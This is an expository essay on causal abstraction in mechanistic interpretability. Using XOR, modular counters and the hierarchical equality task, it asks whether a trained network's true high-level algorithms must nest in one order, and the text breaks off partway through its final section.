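# Can one trained network implement several high-level algorithms that do not nest?

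## How one description of a network can be coarser than another

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function. Researchers call the intermediate results activations. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every weight and activation, but a list of several million multiplications does little to explain why the network answers as it does. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that looks for a shorter description, an algorithm that a person could follow and that the arithmetic, in some sense, carries out.

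People who find such an algorithm tend to call it "the" algorithm of the network, but they can still accept that other descriptions are true. For example, a computer moves bits around in memory and also executes assembly code. Both descriptions are true, and the second is a less detailed account of the same process. If all true descriptions of a network can be put in a single order, each a less detailed account of what the one before it describes, then "the algorithm at this level of detail" picks out exactly one thing. But two algorithms might both be true of a network while neither is a simplified version of the other. Or the network's workings might not determine which algorithm it runs. Telling these possibilities apart requires exact definitions of "description", "true" and "less detailed", which the theory of causal abstraction provides.

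### Networks and algorithms as causal models

The theory starts by treating both the network and the algorithm as causal models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a function that computes its value from the values of other variables. The network, with one variable per neuron, is the low-level model. An algorithm proposed as a description of the network is a high-level model and has far fewer variables.

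The running example is a circuit that checks whether two comparisons give the same result. It has four inputs, A1 to A4, each 0 or 1. B1 is 1 if A1 and A2 are the same, B2 is 1 if A3 and A4 are the same, and the output C is 1 if B1 and B2 are the same. Running the model means setting the inputs and computing forward. Intervening on it means replacing one of the functions with a constant. For example, if B2 is held at 1, it no longer depends on A3 and A4, but C still depends on B1 and B2. A causal model therefore specifies what would happen if an intermediate value differed from the one the inputs produce, as well as the output for each set of inputs.

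Geiger and colleagues compare this circuit with a hand-built network of thirteen neurons: four inputs, two hidden layers of four, and one output. In the first hidden layer, one neuron computes max(0, x1 − x2) and another computes max(0, x2 − x1). Both are zero if the first two inputs are equal, and otherwise one of them is positive. The other two neurons in the layer do the same for the second pair of inputs. It is therefore natural to say that the first two hidden neurons together stand for B1, with equal activations meaning 1 and unequal activations meaning 0.

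A statement of that form is a mapping, and it has two parts. It assigns groups of neurons to variables of the algorithm, and it translates the activations in each group into values of the variable. Some neurons may go unassigned; here the whole second hidden layer does. According to Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, every mapping of this kind breaks down into three operations: dropping some variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. All three throw information away, which is the point of the exercise. (Trained networks usually spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers often recode the activations first, for instance by rotating them. How much recoding to allow is a hard question in its own right.)

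### When a mapping makes a description true

Plenty of mappings are worthless, so there has to be a test. Suppose someone runs the network on an input and then translates the resulting activations into values of the algorithm's variables. Alternatively, they translate the input first and run the algorithm on it. If the algorithm is a faithful description, the two routes end in the same place, and they go on doing so when someone intervenes along the way. Geiger and colleagues write the condition as

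τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

where L is the low-level model, H is the high-level model, i is an intervention on the network, τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The equation has to hold for every i that ω can translate. The case where i does nothing is included, and it covers ordinary running. When the condition holds, H is an abstraction of L, and in this strict sense the algorithm is true of the network.

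The restriction to interventions that ω can translate excludes low-level interventions that have no high-level counterpart. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) illustrates this with the climate of the equatorial Pacific, where a high-level state such as El Niño summarises sea surface temperatures over a grid of locations. Changing the temperature at a single grid point intervenes on only part of a high-level variable, and the high-level model may have no matching intervention. Similarly, overwriting one of the two neurons that together encode B1 in a network need not correspond to setting B1 to any value, and the algorithm is not defective for leaving that intervention out.

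### Interchange interventions

Writing arbitrary activations into a network might push it into states that it never reaches in use. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) instead uses an interchange intervention, which takes its values from the network's own activations. The experimenter first runs the network on one input (the source) and records the activations at some location. The experimenter then runs it on another input (the base) and, partway through, replaces the activations at that location with the recorded ones.

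Their example is a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it first computes x + y at a location L1 and then adds z. Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3), for which the normal answer is 6, and the source input is (4, 5, 6). If L1 carries x + y, then copying its activations from the source run into the base run replaces 1 + 2 with 4 + 5, and the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. The algorithm therefore gives a definite, testable prediction about a situation that no ordinary input creates.

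One such success proves little, because other hypotheses can predict the same output. If L1 carried y + z and the network added x afterwards, the transplant would give 1 + 11, which is also 12. If L1 carried x + z, it would give 10 + 2, which is 12 again. With (4, 6, 9) as the source, the hypotheses that L1 carries x + y, y + z and x + z predict 13, 16 and 15 respectively. The test therefore has to run over many pairs of inputs, ideally all of them.

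Another common method is probing, in which researchers train a small separate model to read some quantity off the activations. Probing shows what information is present at a location, but not whether that information affects the output. Geiger and colleagues constructed a network where a probe finds information that, by design, plays no causal role. An interchange intervention at such a location would leave the output unchanged, so whenever the algorithm predicts a change, the intervention would show that the location does not play the role assigned to it.

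The usual score for all this is interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, define it for one variable of the algorithm at a time. With n possible inputs there are n² pairs of base and source, and

IIA = (number of pairs on which network and algorithm give the same output after the swap) / n².

An IIA of 1 means that every swap produced the output the algorithm predicts. Researchers can't try every input pair on networks of realistic size, so they test a sample. They now also use IIA on large language models. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which studies how Llama handles cyclic concepts, defines IIA as the proportion of input pairs that pass. It swaps a learned subspace of the activations, whereas the examples above swap single neurons.

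A score below 1 is harder to interpret. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) points out that IIA is a global summary and does not show how the failures are distributed over the inputs. An algorithm with an IIA of 0.9 might describe the network perfectly on most inputs and fail completely on one class of them, or it might fail occasionally across all classes. Beckers and colleagues measure approximation more strictly, by the largest discrepancy that any allowed intervention produces, so a large failure is not averaged away. The exact notion is the right starting point for ordering descriptions, because the definitions are fully compatible only in the exact case.

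### Coarser, finer, incomparable

An algorithm can be an abstraction of a network or of another algorithm. If one description is an abstraction of another, it is the coarser of the two, and the other is finer. Geiger and colleagues note, following earlier work, that translations satisfying the consistency condition compose, so an abstraction of an abstraction of a network is itself an abstraction of the network. Therefore, if description A is coarser than B, and B is coarser than C, then A is coarser than C. Two descriptions that differ only in how they name things are abstractions of each other, and they count as one in this ordering.

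Two descriptions are incomparable when neither is an abstraction of the other. Sorting a deck of cards by suit is finer than sorting it by colour, because all cards of a suit have the same colour. But sorting by rank is neither finer nor coarser than sorting by suit, so these two sortings are incomparable. Both are correct, and they don't contradict each other.

Two descriptions conflict when they make contrary claims about the same part of the network, so that at most one of them is true. The literature does not always distinguish conflict from incomparability. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations "incompatible or conflicting" if they share an explanatory goal and a way of simplifying but posit different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. By that definition, the card sorters might well conflict. In the narrower sense used here, two different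 algorithms conflict only if one being true of the network rules out the other, and someone has to show that it does.

In a single order, any two descriptions are comparable, so the whole collection lines up from finest to coarsest. A partial order allows incomparable pairs. A lattice is a partial order in which every pair has a coarsest common refinement (the least detailed description that is finer than both) and a finest common coarsening (the most detailed description that is coarser than both). For suit and rank, the coarsest common refinement is the individual card, and the finest common coarsening is the undivided deck.

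The single-hierarchy assumption holds for a network if, for any two high-level models that are both abstractions of that network, one is an abstraction of the other. The definitions so far do not guarantee this. Composition ensures only that any abstraction of a true description of the network is also true of the network. It does not imply that two abstractions of the same network are related to each other. A single pair of them in which neither is an abstraction of the other would refute the assumption for that network.

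The groupings of any set form a lattice, but variables in a causal model also have a direction of influence, and grouping them can create a circle. For example, consider a model with four variables, where a influences b, c influences d, and there are no other connections. Grouping a with d creates no circle, because c influences the pair and the pair influences b. Grouping b with c creates no circle either. But if both pairs are grouped, each influences the other. *Coarsening Linear Non-Gaussian Causal Models with Cycles* (Madaleno, Pereira and Markham, 2026) states that the groupings that leave a causal graph without circles do form a lattice, but that the finest common coarsening within it may be coarser than the one ordinary set-grouping would give. In the four-variable example, it puts all the variables in one group. The paper's own five-variable illustration has 52 possible groupings,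 of which only 4 are acceptable. Two good descriptions may therefore have less in common than the variables each one merges would suggest.

### Two ways to compute XOR

The smallest useful example of incomparable algorithms comes from exclusive or (XOR), which takes two bits and returns 1 if exactly one is 1. One algorithm computes OR (whether at least one bit is 1) and AND (whether both are), and outputs 1 when OR is 1 and AND is 0. Another computes "first only" (whether the first bit is 1 and the second is 0) and "second only" (the reverse), and outputs 1 when either is 1.

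| Input | OR | AND | First only | Second only | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ordering depends on which inputs each algorithm still distinguishes at its intermediate step. The OR/AND algorithm produces OR = 1 and AND = 0 for both 01 and 10, so it groups the inputs as {00}, {01, 10}, {11}. The first-only/second-only algorithm produces two zeros for both 00 and 11, so its grouping is {00, 11}, {01}, {10}.

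Neither grouping refines the other, so the two algorithms are incomparable. For the OR/AND algorithm to be an abstraction of the other, with inputs matched to inputs and output to output, some function would have to compute OR and AND from "first only" and "second only". No function can, because "first only" and "second only" are both 0 for inputs 00 and 11, while OR is 0 for 00 and 1 for 11. Nor can a function compute "first only" from OR and AND, because inputs 01 and 10 give the same values of OR and AND but different values of "first only".

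Their coarsest common refinement separates every pair of inputs that at least one of them separates, which gives {00}, {01}, {10} and {11}. Their finest common coarsening merges every pair that at least one of them merges, which gives {00, 11} and {01, 10} and so groups inputs by their XOR output. The two algorithms therefore agree on the answer but share no intermediate grouping between the raw input and the answer.

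Two algorithms can have different formulas and still be the same description in the ordering. An algorithm built from OR and NAND (the negation of AND) groups the inputs exactly as one built from OR and AND does, because NAND is AND with its two values swapped.

The two XOR algorithms do not conflict merely because they group the inputs differently. An abstraction that merges 01 and 10 leaves out the difference between them, which is compatible with the network representing that difference somewhere. A conflict would arise from a stronger claim, such as that a given layer contains only OR and AND, because finding "first only" in that layer would contradict it.

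### What a hidden layer rules out

Consider a network for XOR with two hidden neurons, max(0, a + b) and max(0, a + b − 1), where a and b are the two bits. The output is the first neuron minus twice the second, and anything above one half counts as 1. Since both neurons depend only on the sum of the bits, the inputs 01 and 10 produce identical activations, namely 1 and 0. A mapping that receives identical activations returns identical values. So no mapping, however elaborate, can find "first only" in this layer, and the first-only/second-only algorithm is out of the running at that point in the network. Geiger and colleagues make the general remark: if two inputs produce the same activations in a group of neurons but require different values of the matching variable, the abstraction fails for that assignment of neurons. (It might still succeed elsewhere. Before the hidden layer, the two inputs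 are of course still distinct.)

The thirteen-neuron network from earlier shows the reverse case. For inputs of 0 and 1, its neurons max(0, x1 − x2) and max(0, x2 − x1) compute "first only" and "second only". Both are zero for 00 and for 11, so the OR/AND algorithm cannot be found in that pair of neurons.

In a trained network, the activations for 01 and 10 will usually differ slightly, and a sufficiently flexible mapping could use that difference to tell them apart. How firmly a near-merger rules anything out therefore depends on which mappings are allowed.

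A layer that clearly distinguishes all four inputs is consistent with both algorithms, since the values of OR, AND, "first only" and "second only" are all functions of its state. But this is weak evidence for either algorithm, because the input layer also distinguishes all four inputs, even though it computes nothing.

### Permitting is not implementing

Suppose a network has four hidden neurons, one for each of the middle columns of the table above, and its output is the OR neuron minus the AND neuron, with zero weight on the other two. The third neuron carries the correct value of "first only" on every input, and a probe would easily find it there, but the neuron has no effect on the output. If we run the network on the base input 00 and swap in the third neuron's activation from the source input 10, the output should flip to 1 under the first-only/second-only algorithm, but it stays at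 0.

Swapping the idle neuron gives the output the algorithm predicts on 11 of the 16 pairs of base and source, for an IIA of about 0.69. In those 11 pairs, the algorithm predicts that the swap will make no difference, either because base and source have the same value of "first only" or because "second only" already determines the output. A neuron with no influence on the output can therefore score more than two thirds, which is a useful baseline when an IIA of 0.7 or 0.8 is presented as partial support for an algorithm. The OR and AND neurons in the same network score 16 out of 16.

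Interventions can also distinguish algorithms that behave identically on all ordinary data. For example, changing the last step of the second algorithm from "either is 1" to "exactly one is 1" makes no difference on real inputs, because "first only" and "second only" are never both 1. An interchange intervention can make them both 1 by running the base input 01 with the value of "first only" taken from input 10. The original algorithm then outputs 1, while the modified one outputs 0.

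A recent experiment includes something like the idle neuron. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) studied networks that take three handwritten digits as input. The first digit is a pointer. If it is below 5, the network should select the left digit, and otherwise the right one, then report whether the selected digit is 5 or more. A separate unit encodes each digit, and every candidate algorithm in the study assumes that the pointer's unit controls the selection. In three "bypass" networks, a second encoder controls it instead. This encoder agrees with the pointer's unit on every observed image, so the candidate algorithms fit the observed data exactly, even though setting the pointer's unit to a new value has no effect.

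The researchers' method decides efficiently between rival algorithms by choosing interventions on which the remaining candidates disagree and discarding the candidates that fail. It stops when no disagreement is left within a set limit on how far an intervention may depart from the observed image. When the experimenters allowed interventions on the internal unit of the bypass networks, 97% of runs at the wider of two limits certified an algorithm that was false of the network. All the candidates agreed about the pointer's unit, so no disagreement led the method to test it. Twenty more interventions, picked at random, exposed 69% of the false certificates. An experiment designed to choose between two algorithms can therefore leave untested whatever they share.

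Even a thorough set of interventions does not always identify a single algorithm. Méloux and colleagues tested only two candidate algorithms on one small trained XOR network, and both reached an IIA of 1.

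## The case that a network's levels form a single order

Interpretability researchers often say they have found "the circuit" for some behaviour, meaning the part of the network that produces that behaviour. Méloux and colleagues collected such phrases from six papers, and they know of no work on circuits that explicitly states the assumption that a circuit is unique. The assumption could still be a good one. The reasons for it come from an old picture of how the sciences fit together, theorems about coarse descriptions, and the fact that trained networks give correct answers on inputs they have never seen.

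### Layers of science and levels of analysis

Oppenheim and Putnam, in *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis* (1958), arranged the objects of science by what they are made of: elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, multicellular organisms, social groups. A theory about one layer reduces to a theory about the layer below if the lower theory explains every observation the upper one does and is at least as well systematised. Successive reductions combine, so if neurons explain psychological laws, biochemistry explains neurons and atomic physics explains biochemistry, then psychology has in principle been reduced to physics, even though nobody could derive one person's behaviour directly from particles. Oppenheim and Putnam thought this kind of unity credible enough to adopt as a working hypothesis, but did not claim to have established it.

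Oppenheim and Putnam's picture orders layers of things, not the theories about them. In a network, the layers would be single neurons at the bottom, groups of neurons above them and an algorithm above those. Several theories can concern the things on one layer, and none of the six conditions that Oppenheim and Putnam place on their layers requires those theories to reduce to one another. The conditions do require a single lowest layer, but two incomparable algorithms meet that requirement if both reduce to the same neurons.

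Oppenheim and Putnam also noticed that reduction becomes trivial if anyone may invent vocabulary for the lower layer. If we define "Tran" as the property of being an atom of a transparent substance, we can "explain" why water is transparent by saying that its atoms are Tran. To block this, they attach to each layer a list of the terms scientists already use for it. Interpretability has no agreed list for neurons, so reducing an algorithm to a network is informative only to the extent that we restrict how researchers may describe the activations.

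The other source is Marr, whose book *Vision* (1982) distinguishes three levels at which one can understand an information-processing device. His example is a cash register. The top level covers what the machine computes and why. It adds, because addition is the only operation that satisfies the rules of shopping: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total, and a refund cancels a purchase. The middle level covers how numbers are represented and which algorithm adds them, and the bottom level covers the physical machinery.

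The top-level description of the task is unique, but it does not determine the algorithm. Marr calls the levels "coupled, but only loosely". A machine can add in decimal or in binary, and even with the representation fixed, several algorithms are often possible.

Marr assumed, without arguing for it, that a particular brain uses one particular algorithm. He and Tomaso Poggio proposed two algorithms for stereo matching, which recovers depth by comparing the images from the two eyes. Both algorithms implemented the same computational theory. Experiments on human perception persuaded them that the brain uses something roughly like the second algorithm and not the first. Such experiments can distinguish between algorithms because different algorithms fail in different ways when pushed to their limits. Each of Marr's three levels concerns a different question, so the levels do not order algorithms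 by detail. For example, one level explains why a cash register adds and another explains how it carries digits, but the first explanation is not a less detailed version of the second.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

Someone who speaks of "the algorithm" of a network may have any of these in mind:

- **Nesting:** of any two true descriptions of a network, one is coarser than the other. This is the single-hierarchy assumption.
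- **One per grain:** at a given level of detail, only one description is true.
- **Convergence:** different networks trained on one task end up with the same algorithm.

If a network's high-level descriptions nest, there is at most one at each grain, at least if we measure grain by the number of states a description distinguishes. This is because if one grouping of states is at least as coarse as another and has the same number of groups, the two are identical.

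The reverse does not hold. Suppose that exactly four groupings of the suits in a deck of cards are "true": all four separate; clubs and diamonds merged, with hearts and spades separate; the two colours; and everything in one group. These have four, three, two and one groups, so there is exactly one per grain. But neither the three-group grouping nor the colours is coarser than the other, because the three-group one merges clubs with diamonds, which the colours keep apart, and separates hearts from diamonds, which the colours merge.

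Convergence implies neither of the other claims. In the most extreme case, every training run ends with exactly the same weights. The networks then share every true description, including any pair of incomparable ones. For example, suppose each network reads two bits and copies each bit to its own output. "The first output copies the first bit" and "the second output copies the second bit" are both true abstractions, and each drops the bit that the other keeps. They have the same grain, and neither is an abstraction of the other. Defining convergence as ending up with one algorithm *and no other* would assume the uniqueness that is in dispute.

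Some of the evidence concerns whether different networks converge on the same algorithm. Researchers have proposed a shared algorithm for modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock). *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes the hypothesis of universality of learned concepts, which holds that all neural systems develop the same concepts and mechanisms at sufficient scale. If this hypothesis is true, a finding about one network is likely to carry over to the next, but it would still be an open question how many descriptions are true of each network.

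Someone who holds that a network has only one description at each grain can reasonably reply that some apparent counterexamples are one description under two names. In one XOR network that Méloux and colleagues trained, two of the formulas that pass their causal test use the same pair of neurons. In one formula the neurons compute OR and NAND, and in the other they compute NOR and AND. Méloux and colleagues count these as two algorithms, but they are a single description because they differ only by swapping 0 and 1, like the OR/AND and OR/NAND versions of XOR.

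### The coarsest grouping that keeps every effect

The best-known formal result in this area concerns images and behaviour. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, asked which feature of an image causes some target behaviour T, when nobody has specified the candidate features in advance. They put two images i and j in the same causal class when

P(T | man(I = i)) = P(T | man(I = j)),

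where man(I = i) means changing the image to i while leaving everything else in the world alone. The visual cause of T is the variable that records which class an image belongs to.

In their example, a horizontal bar in the image makes the behaviour, T, more likely. A hidden factor also makes T more likely and puts vertical bars into images. A vertical bar therefore predicts T, but painting one into an image has no effect on T. Images with and without vertical bars are therefore separated when grouped by what they *predict* about T, but not when grouped by what they *cause*.

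By their Causal Coarsening Theorem, the causal grouping is a coarsening of the predictive grouping for almost all probability distributions that produce that predictive grouping. "Almost all" means that exceptions exist but have measure zero. The theorem assumes that the images come from a discrete set, that the behaviour comes after the image in time, and that the image does not depict the behaviour. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) extends the result to continuous variables by sorting their values into bins, which matters here because activations are continuous. The theorem lets a researcher learn the predictive groups from passive observation and then run only one experiment per group to see which of them to merge.

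That theorem compares a causal grouping with a predictive one, so it does not by itself single out a best description. The later *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2016) gives a uniqueness result, and drops the assumption that someone has already specified the effect. It groups the states of the cause by what they bring about, and the states of the effect by what brings them about. This pair of groupings is the coarsest from which one can exactly recover the probability of every detailed effect under every manipulation. It is unique because "has the same effects as" sorts all states into one definite set of classes, and a grouping that loses no information may split those classes but can never merge them.

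For XOR, if the target is the network's output, the coarsest lossless grouping of the four inputs sorts them only by the answer, which is all that the OR/AND and first-only/second-only algorithms have in common. The result therefore identifies a unique coarsest description but gives no basis for choosing between the two algorithms below it. A different target, such as the state of the next layer, would give a different grouping.

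Descriptions coarser than the lossless one can also fail to nest, as Chalupka and colleagues' own simulation of 100 neurons responding to images shows. A horizontal bar makes one population of neurons fire a joint pulse with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar puts the same population into a 30 Hz rhythm with probability 0.8. From 10,000 simulated trials, their algorithm recovered a cause with four states: horizontal bar, vertical bar, both, and neither. But "horizontal bar or not" is also a legitimate cause, with "pulse or not" as its effect, and so is "vertical bar or not", with the rhythm as its effect. They call these subsidiary causes. Each is a coarsening of the four-state cause, but neither is a coarsening of the other, and combining them gives the original four states.

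Chalupka and colleagues add that almost all systems of this kind have no subsidiary causes, which supports the single-order view. Subsidiary causes require exact equalities between probabilities, and a system picked at random will not have them. However, training does not pick networks at random. Chalupka and colleagues also regard non-interacting subsidiary causes as a strong sign of independent physical mechanisms, which interpretability researchers hope to find. So the systems that nest because they have no subsidiary causes are those with the fewest such mechanisms to find.

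*Software in the natural world* (2024) studies coarse descriptions that are causally closed, roughly in the sense that lower-level detail adds nothing to them, and proves that they are "hierarchically organised as a lattice". A hierarchy in this sense can be a single chain, but it need not be. The arrangement with the two kinds of bar is also a lattice, with two incomparable descriptions between the four-state cause and a description with only one state.

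### Variables that two observers must share

Another formal result, from Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* (2025), concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same probabilistic predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is.

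A latent *mediates* between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent once we know its value. It is *redundant* if we can work out its value from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone. A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. We can work out the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once we know it, the detailed state of one chunk doesn't help us predict that of a distant one.

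The central theorem is that any mediating latent determines any redundant one. X₁ and X₂ each contain the redundant information, and the mediator accounts for everything they share, so it must contain that information too. So if Alice's latent is natural and Bob's mediates, hers is a function of his. If both are natural, each is a function of the other, and they are the same variable up to renaming.

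Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no weaker condition would give Alice her guarantee. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, because each trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂. Alice's latent must therefore be recoverable from each of them separately, which is the redundancy condition.

The results still hold approximately when their conditions are only approximately met. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, records the majority result, and then repeats the process. Knowing the second batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

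A natural latent is coarser than or equivalent to every mediating latent, and finer than or equivalent to every redundant latent. That is a stronger result than having one distinguished description at the end of the order, and it is perhaps the best formal support for the single-order view. But neither the finer latents nor the coarser ones need form a chain. Bob's two options show this for the finer latents. The complete state of one chunk of gas fixes the temperature, and so does the complete state of another chunk, but neither chunk's state fixes the other's. On the coarser side, a natural latent with four values has functions that do not nest, just as the four suits do.

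Natural latents do not always exist. An exact one exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and knowing that shared value makes X₁ and X₂ independent. The theorem also requires Bob's latents to fully explain how X₁ and X₂ are connected. It applies to the variables an agent uses to model the world and does not cover the steps by which the agent computes them, so two networks could both represent temperature but compute it with different algorithms. The result therefore supports convergence on certain variables more directly than it supports nesting. The same is true of condensation, a newer theory that *research directions in condensation* describes as being about how descriptions of the world divide into conceptual parts. Its objectivity theorem gives conditions under which two people who organise the same data efficiently will arrive at nearly equivalent variables.

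### Generalisation and the shortest description

A less formal argument probably persuades most people. There are 10,000 ways to add two numbers between 0 and 99. Suppose a network trains on 3,000 of these sums and then gets the other 7,000 right. It cannot be looking the answers up, so its weights must encode some regularity that covers both sets. A regularity permits a shorter description, as when an equation and a starting position replace a long table of a pendulum's positions. So a short rule should capture what the network does, and the shortest such rule has a good claim to be its algorithm. Coarser descriptions would then be summaries of that rule.

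Ayonrinde and Jaburi develop this into the most explicit defence of uniqueness in the interpretability literature. They equate structure with compressibility, and their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), holds that good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities. A network's "ur-explanation" is their term for the ideal account of its behaviour in terms of its learned internal structure. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer, so matching the outputs alone is not enough.

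They use the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science to show that ur-explanations exist and that researchers can find them. The argument holds that the success of our best theories would be a miracle if they were not at least roughly true. They first apply it to the network itself, arguing that a network that predicts new cases well must have internal structure that corresponds to something real. They then apply it to explanations of the network, arguing that an explanation that correctly predicts the activations at every layer, including under intervention, must come close to the ur-explanation. They conclude that the ur-explanation is unique.

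The last step does not follow. The argument gives a reason to believe any explanation that succeeds, so if two different explanations succeed, it supports both and rules out neither unless they conflict. Uniqueness is easy to establish at the finest level, where the explanation is the complete record of a network's computation on an input, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out is always available and rarely illuminating. It is harder to establish for anything simpler. They also endorse a remark by the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob that one can only ever interpret a network "at a given scale of precision", and they add that what counts as precision is itself a choice. This suggests reading their view as the claim that there is one best explanation at each scale of precision.

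Even that depends on how we measure length. With AND, OR and NOT as the basic operations, the OR/AND algorithm for XOR takes four operations and the first-only/second-only algorithm takes five. If we add "x but not y" as a basic operation, each takes three. In any two general-purpose languages, an algorithm's shortest descriptions differ in length by at most a fixed amount, so the choice of language hardly matters for very long descriptions. But that amount can easily exceed the difference in description length between two rival algorithms.

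Even if we settle on a language and there are no ties, so that each grain has one best description, these descriptions need not nest. Suppose a number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and we summarise it by saying which of a few intervals it is in. With two intervals, cutting at 1/2 minimises the average squared error. With three, cutting at 1/3 and 2/3 does. The middle third straddles 1/2, so knowing that the number is in it does not tell us which half the number is in. The two-interval summary is therefore not a coarsening of the three-interval one, although each is the unique best at its grain.

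Information theorists have studied this problem under the name successive refinement. A sender gives one receiver a rough description and a second receiver the same description plus a supplement. *An Information-Theoretic Justification for Model Pruning* (2021) notes that this is in general worse than writing a separate description for each receiver, because the second has to reuse a message designed for the first. In some cases reuse is just as good. *Successive Refinement of Abstract Sources* (2017) credits William Equitz and Thomas Cover with the condition for this, that the best rough description must be obtainable from the best detailed one without going back to the source. The single-order view requires a network's best descriptions to meet a similar condition, and the fact that a network generalises does not show that they do.

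Nesting fails most clearly when the descriptions serve different purposes. *The Multi-layer Information Bottleneck Problem* (2017) considers a source made of two independent parts and, for each part, the shortest description that preserves a given amount of information about it. The best description for each part contains nothing about the other. A defender of nesting can object that levels of description should share a target, which is reasonable for a network with a single output. But a network that computes two unrelated quantities from the same input has no single target, and the best account of how it computes one quantity does not help describe how it computes the other.

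## The case that several true descriptions do not nest

Elementary arithmetic supplies pairs of exact abstractions that refute the single-hierarchy assumption, and proving that they don't nest takes only a few lines.

### A counter that adds modulo 12

A counter with twelve states can run from 0 to 11, going up by 1 at each step, and then return to 0. If we record only the remainder when the count is divided by 4, the sequence 0, 1, 2, 3 repeats, even at the wrap from 11 to 0, where the remainder goes from 3 to 0. We can therefore predict the next remainder from the present one without knowing the count. The prediction still holds after an intervention. If someone sets the counter to 3, 7 or 11, the remainder is 3 and the next one is 0. So counting modulo 4 is an exact abstraction of the counter, and counting modulo 6 is another, for the same reasons.

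Neither remainder determines the other. The counts 0 and 4 have the same remainder modulo 4 but not modulo 6, and the counts 0 and 6 have the same remainder modulo 6 but not modulo 4. The two descriptions share only whether the count is odd or even, so their finest common coarsening is counting modulo 2. Together they determine the count, because the twelve counts produce twelve different pairs of remainders. Their coarsest common refinement is therefore counting modulo 12, which is the original counter.

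Not every remainder gives an exact description. The counts 1 and 11 both have remainder 1 modulo 5, but the counts that follow them, 2 and 0, have different remainders. The current remainder modulo 5 therefore does not always determine the next one.

In general, a grouping of the counts modulo n is exact only if it groups them by their remainder modulo some divisor d of n. Exact means that whenever two counts share a group, their successors do too. Suppose x and y both share a group with 0. Moving x and 0 forward y steps shows that x + y shares a group with y, and therefore with 0. The counts grouped with 0 are thus closed under addition, and in arithmetic modulo n the only such sets are the multiples of some divisor d of n. Every other group is a shifted copy of this one, so the groups are the remainders modulo d. Conversely, every divisor of n gives an exact grouping. The same result holds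 for adding two arbitrary numbers modulo n, since a grouping that is exact for all additions must be exact for adding 1.

There are more than four million ways to group twelve counts, but only six are exact: the remainders modulo 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12. One grouping is coarser than another when its modulus divides the other's, so three pairs are incomparable: 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 6. A different mapping would not put all six groupings in a single order, because the exact groupings of a six-state counter have 1, 2, 3 or 6 groups, and none of them is a four-state counter.

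The exact groupings form a single order only when n is a power of one prime. For n = 8 they are the remainders modulo 1, 2, 4 and 8, and each modulus divides the next. If two different primes divide n, neither of the remainders modulo those primes determines the other. If n is prime, the only exact groupings are the full count and the one that keeps no information. Experiments on modular addition often use a prime modulus such as 113, so rival accounts of those networks have to differ about the steps by which the network computes the sum, not about which remainders to keep.

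The modulo 4 and modulo 6 descriptions predict different things, so one can still object that levels should predict the same thing. That objection does not apply to algorithms that take the same inputs and give the same output.

### The hierarchical equality task

Psychologists have long used the hierarchical equality task to test reasoning about relations. It presents two pairs of objects and asks whether the relation within the first pair, same or different, is also the relation within the second. The answer is "true" for AABB and for ABCD, and "false" for ABCC. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, trained a small network on this task. They represented each object by a list of random numbers and tested the network on lists it had never seen. In the version that *The Non-Linear Representation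 Dilemma* (2025) uses, each object is a list of four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. (The circuit that checks whether two comparisons of bits agree is the same task with only two possible objects.)

Call the objects w, x, y and z. Let L record whether w equals x, and let R record whether y equals z. Three algorithms give the correct answer on every input:

| Algorithm | Intermediate variables | How it computes the output |
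|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | L and R | checks whether L equals R |
| Left only | L | compares y with z and checks whether the result equals L |
| Right only | R | compares w with x and checks whether the result equals R |

Geiger and colleagues tested the first two. The right-only algorithm is the mirror image of the left-only one.

The left-only algorithm is an abstraction of the both-equalities algorithm. The mapping keeps the inputs, L and the output, and drops R. If we intervene to set L to 1, the both-equalities algorithm outputs "true" exactly when R is 1, which is when y equals z. The left-only algorithm does the same. The two algorithms also match when we set L to 0 and under any intervention on the inputs. By symmetry, the right-only algorithm is also an abstraction of the both-equalities algorithm.

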